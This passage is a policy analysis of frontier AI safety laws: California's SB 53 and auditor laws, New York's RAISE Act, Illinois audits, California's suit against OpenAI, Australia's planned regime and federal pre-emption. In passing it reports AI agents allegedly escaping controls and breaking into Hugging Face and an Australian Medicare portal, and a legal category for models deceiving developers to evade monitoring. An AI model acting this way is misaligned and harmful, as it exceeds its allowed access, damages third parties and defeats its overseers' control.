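SB 53 does more to standardise definitions than methods. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In the frameworks SaferAI's researchers scored, xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands. Companies can keep these higher thresholds in their voluntary policies, but the documents California requires must address the law's lower one.

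The harm must also result from one of three things: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Anthropic dropped cyber attacks as a category in its own policy, but it must still tell California how it approaches attacks that a model carries out by itself. The definition seems to leave out attacks that a criminal directs himself using a model, as well as a large rise in ordinary cybercrime if no single incident costs more than $1 billion.

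The statute also addresses marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot discount dangerous information just because a rival's model already provides it. In the earlier example of the hazardous laboratory step, this reasoning favours comparing a new model with a search engine, which gives an increase of 20 percentage points instead of two. By contrast, NIST's second draft of AI 800-1 included existing AI models in the baseline. But the statute's exclusion covers only information, and companies still choose their own baseline for measuring practical help.

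SB 53's most direct reference to shared practice is weaker. A large developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The law does not name any standards, define industry consensus, or require developers to adopt particular standards or practices. A company could probably comply by stating that it reviews NIST's guidance every year and uses the parts it finds helpful.

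The clause still gives documents such as the Frontier Model Forum's reports a new use, because developers must take a public position on practices of this kind. It would be more useful if companies had to name each relevant practice and explain any decision not to follow it. The clause may also give private drafters some influence over the law. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their standards authority, they will be able to argue that its standards represent industry consensus, even if companies outside it had no say.

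In its findings, the legislature said that developers' reporting was not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but does not provide a template, so two companies can comply with summaries that are too different to compare.

### When federal guidance can satisfy state law

Voluntary federal guidance can also gain legal force under SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious AI incidents, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The designated document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but it does not have to require reports to California.

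A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the office. As long as it meets the federal standard, it complies with the state's reporting rules. If it falls short, it violates California law and risks the same fine of up to $1 million. Guidance that isn't binding under federal law would therefore become binding in California for a developer that chose to follow it. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer meets the conditions.

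This is the closest any of these laws comes to the role the Frontier Model Forum imagined for government guidance, but it covers only incident reporting, so a developer could not use NIST's advice on thresholds or safeguards to replace its framework. The ten practices that federal agencies published in October 2026 would also be hard to designate. Under them, developers meet their legal duties to report and then voluntarily send further details, so designating them would send developers back to California's own rules.

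The federal agencies and California also count very different events. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: a breach of the model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

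The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the fourth kind, and whether it did is debatable. A developer that recorded 12 control incidents and 20 near-misses under the federal definition might not have to report any of them to California. If a future federal document set a deadline and kept the October definition, California could designate it as a stricter standard. Companies could still choose whether to use it, and few would accept a much broader duty unless it spared them from reporting the same event several times.

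Updating the statute is slower. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a covered developer. It must consider international standards and align with federal definitions where they suit the law's purpose. But only the legislature can make these changes, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

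### New York moves closer and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred releases of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

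| | RAISE as first passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers spending over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Bars some releases | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

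New York made its law more consistent with California's by dropping its most demanding rule, a ban on models that were too dangerous. Under the ban, the state would have had to decide for itself which models those were, and developers would have had to comply even if their own frameworks allowed the models. New York kept its shorter deadline and a higher fine for repeat violations, and it added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

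Illinois went further than either with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, similar to the provision California dropped. Developers are unlikely to run a separate safety process for one state, so audits in Illinois could affect their safety practices everywhere.

Audits respond to the main criticism of SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks and report them, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but these measures only help if someone knows of a violation and is willing to report it. If outsiders noticed one violation in ten and auditors noticed six in ten,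 the expected fine for a violation carrying California's $1 million maximum would rise from $100,000 to $600,000.

As with the White House accord, an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could pass two developers with very different thresholds. Such audits would make companies more truthful about their practices but would not make those practices more alike.

### A register of auditors, but no duty to hire one

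California has since turned to regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as a way to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the CBS headline suggests otherwise.

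Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, anyone in California must register before selling or carrying out an audit of AI controls that state law requires. Auditors must describe their procedures with reference to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST, and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity or evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months.

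SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" credentialed by the state. Mondaq notes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by AI, which gives developers a reason to pay for one even though they don't have to. It also gives them a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, since a favourable report helps them more in court than a critical one.

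The independence rules do not address the problem seen in the Gujarat experiment, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. California's register of auditors would make it easier for the state to assign them at random, but the laws, as Mondaq describes them, let companies choose their own.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the statutory deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. These organisations would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, but with a state credential, their authority would not depend solely on the company's invitation.

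### What SB 53's first year showed

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should carry out SB 53, which had then been in force for just over ten months. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. This evidence is supposed to help legislators decide what to require later, so that they neither write poor methods into law nor wait until a disaster.

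The verification half of this bargain is still developing. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat some basic questions as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. California can't yet expect different companies' frameworks to be comparable, because it hasn't settled how detailed they must be.

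Singer and colleagues nevertheless call SB 53 a critical first step and point out that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Their group knows the subject well but has close ties to the state and to AI developers. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

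The public has little evidence of its own about SB 53's first year. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders still can't count the incidents that companies have reported. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told a conference in February 2026 that it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

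### California sues OpenAI under older laws

California's largest enforcement case so far relies on laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

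OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. It said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested any of the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

California likely used the older laws because of what a court can order under them. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that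 it had followed its framework.

The suit shows another way a voluntary statement can become binding. If a company tells the public that it constantly monitors its tests but doesn't, a court may treat the statement as deceptive even though no law required constant monitoring. This risk makes companies more careful about what they claim, but it may also make them claim less, which would leave outsiders with fewer details to compare.

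If every leading developer has the same problem, OpenAI can also argue that its safeguards were normal for the industry. But the court in the *T.J. Hooper* tugboat case held that a whole industry can be careless. A judgment against OpenAI could therefore set a minimum standard for testing agents that other developers would have to take seriously, though a ruling might take years and would depend on the facts of one attack.

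The investigation also shows the limits of SB 53's disclosures. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had not answered the office's detailed questions about other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI's responses to the state's subpoenas consisted largely of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. But investigators need records of what agents did, which these summaries don't provide.

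### Australia's plan after the Medicare incident

Australia is planning a law partly because of another incident involving OpenAI's agents. An agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, which called the disclosure inadequate. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline might not have applied to a similar incident in California, because a break-in that injures nobody is hard to fit into its definition of a reportable incident.

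On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate compulsory protections for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

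- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The third and sixth duties go well beyond SB 53, which only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors and standards. Under the sixth, a developer might have to adopt a better test soon after the regulator recognised it, without a new law. This would help the law keep up with safety science. It would also matter a great deal who writes the updates, since a company could be bound by text written after parliament voted.

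The government has published no draft law. It has not yet defined a frontier company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident, or specified what "rapidly" means. If it uses California's definition of an incident, another break-in like the one at the Medicare portal might go unreported. An official review of that incident, published on the same day as the plan, suggests a better approach. One of its 18 recommendations is that the government consider compulsory reporting, with fixed deadlines, for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents involving agents.

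The review also recommends exploring limits on how regulators can use what companies disclose about incidents and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee had given similar advice in October, but the announcement did not mention it. Such limits would protect developers roughly as the American aviation system protects pilots who report their own mistakes. Without this protection, a company that has seen California sue OpenAI has good reason to let its lawyers edit every report. But a company could also disclose serious misconduct to avoid punishment if the protection is too broad. The Australian government has accepted the review's recommendations, so the details will depend on the drafting.

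### Proposals for a federal law

One American law would be easier for developers to follow than several, and the Trump administration has used this argument against state laws. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order seeking a uniform national policy. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarises the order's claim that the states would otherwise create 50 different regimes, which would be especially hard for start-ups to comply with. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them (known as pre-emption). Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law where this happens.

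Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected. They welcomed federal action but wanted to keep their own powers in the meantime, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress left pre-emption out of the final defence bill.

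Pre-emption would make the law more uniform, but its effect on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. Illinois could keep requiring audits if Congress adopted SB 53's duties as a minimum, but not if it adopted them as a maximum. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, while ARI thinks it is unsuitable because it lacks verification. Both positions are reasonable if Wiener means a minimum and ARI is worried about a maximum.

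A federal law could also require government testing of AI models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. OpenAI has also called for government testing before release.

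One tester applying the same methods to every model would do more for consistency than any duty to publish a framework, but a flaw in those methods would affect the results for every model. The proposal also needs a well-staffed agency, and CAISSI currently lacks the money and stable leadership for the job. If the agency took three months to examine each model, it would delay harmless products as well as dangerous ones, and officials under pressure to hurry might approve dangerous ones.

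Testing before release also comes too late for some of the most serious incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and one of the two models involved had not been released. A federal law that applied only from release would have left OpenAI free to run that evaluation. SB 53 is better in this respect because it covers internal use, though mainly by requiring companies to assess the risk and report it to the state.

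The companies' proposals deserve the same scrutiny as their standards authority. Anthropic's chief executive released legislative proposals on 30 November, so two of the leading developers are helping shape rules that would bind their rivals. Their experience makes the proposals worth reading, but a company is likely to find a rule sensible if it already does what the rule requires.

### Different laws or different frameworks

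Critics of state regulation worry mainly about fragmentation. In his testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York, and warned of a confusing and costly patchwork. On safety, the Civitas Institute suggests that if states regulate how companies train models, their laws may impose different risk profiles on development, and a mistake in California would affect users everywhere.

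The number of bills overstates the problem for frontier safety, because most AI bills concern other subjects and most never become law. By October 2026 three states had enacted frontier laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and this consensus extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A state may also amend its law to avoid a conflict, as New York did.

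Some remaining differences are easy to handle. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's normal one. Differences in definitions cause more trouble, since a company may have to investigate the same event separately under each law to find out whether it counts as an incident. Direct conflicts would be worse. For example, one state could require a company to publish details that another required it to keep secret. The state laws do not appear to contain any such conflicts so far.

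The greater danger at present is that developers continue to differ even though the laws agree with one another. One developer might hold back a model if it estimates a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe, and another might do so at 0.01%. Both could describe their thresholds, follow them and comply with SB 53, because the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" contains no number. The first would accept a hundred times as much risk as the second, and an annual audit could still confirm that each had kept to its own threshold.

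This arrangement has some advantages while nobody knows which thresholds are right. Developers can correct their methods without waiting for legislators, and researchers can compare the results using the published frameworks. But the comparison works only if companies disclose the same things, and SB 53 lets them choose the format and much of the detail. A common template covering the baseline, testing budget, threshold and result would still allow companies to disagree but require them to do so publicly.

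States could similarly reduce duplication by all accepting the same incident report if it is strict enough, as California's clause on federal guidance already allows. For that to work, the federal government would have to write a reporting standard at least as strict as California's and leave Illinois free to require audits. On the second condition, the president's wish for uniform rules conflicts with the attorneys general's wish to keep their powers.
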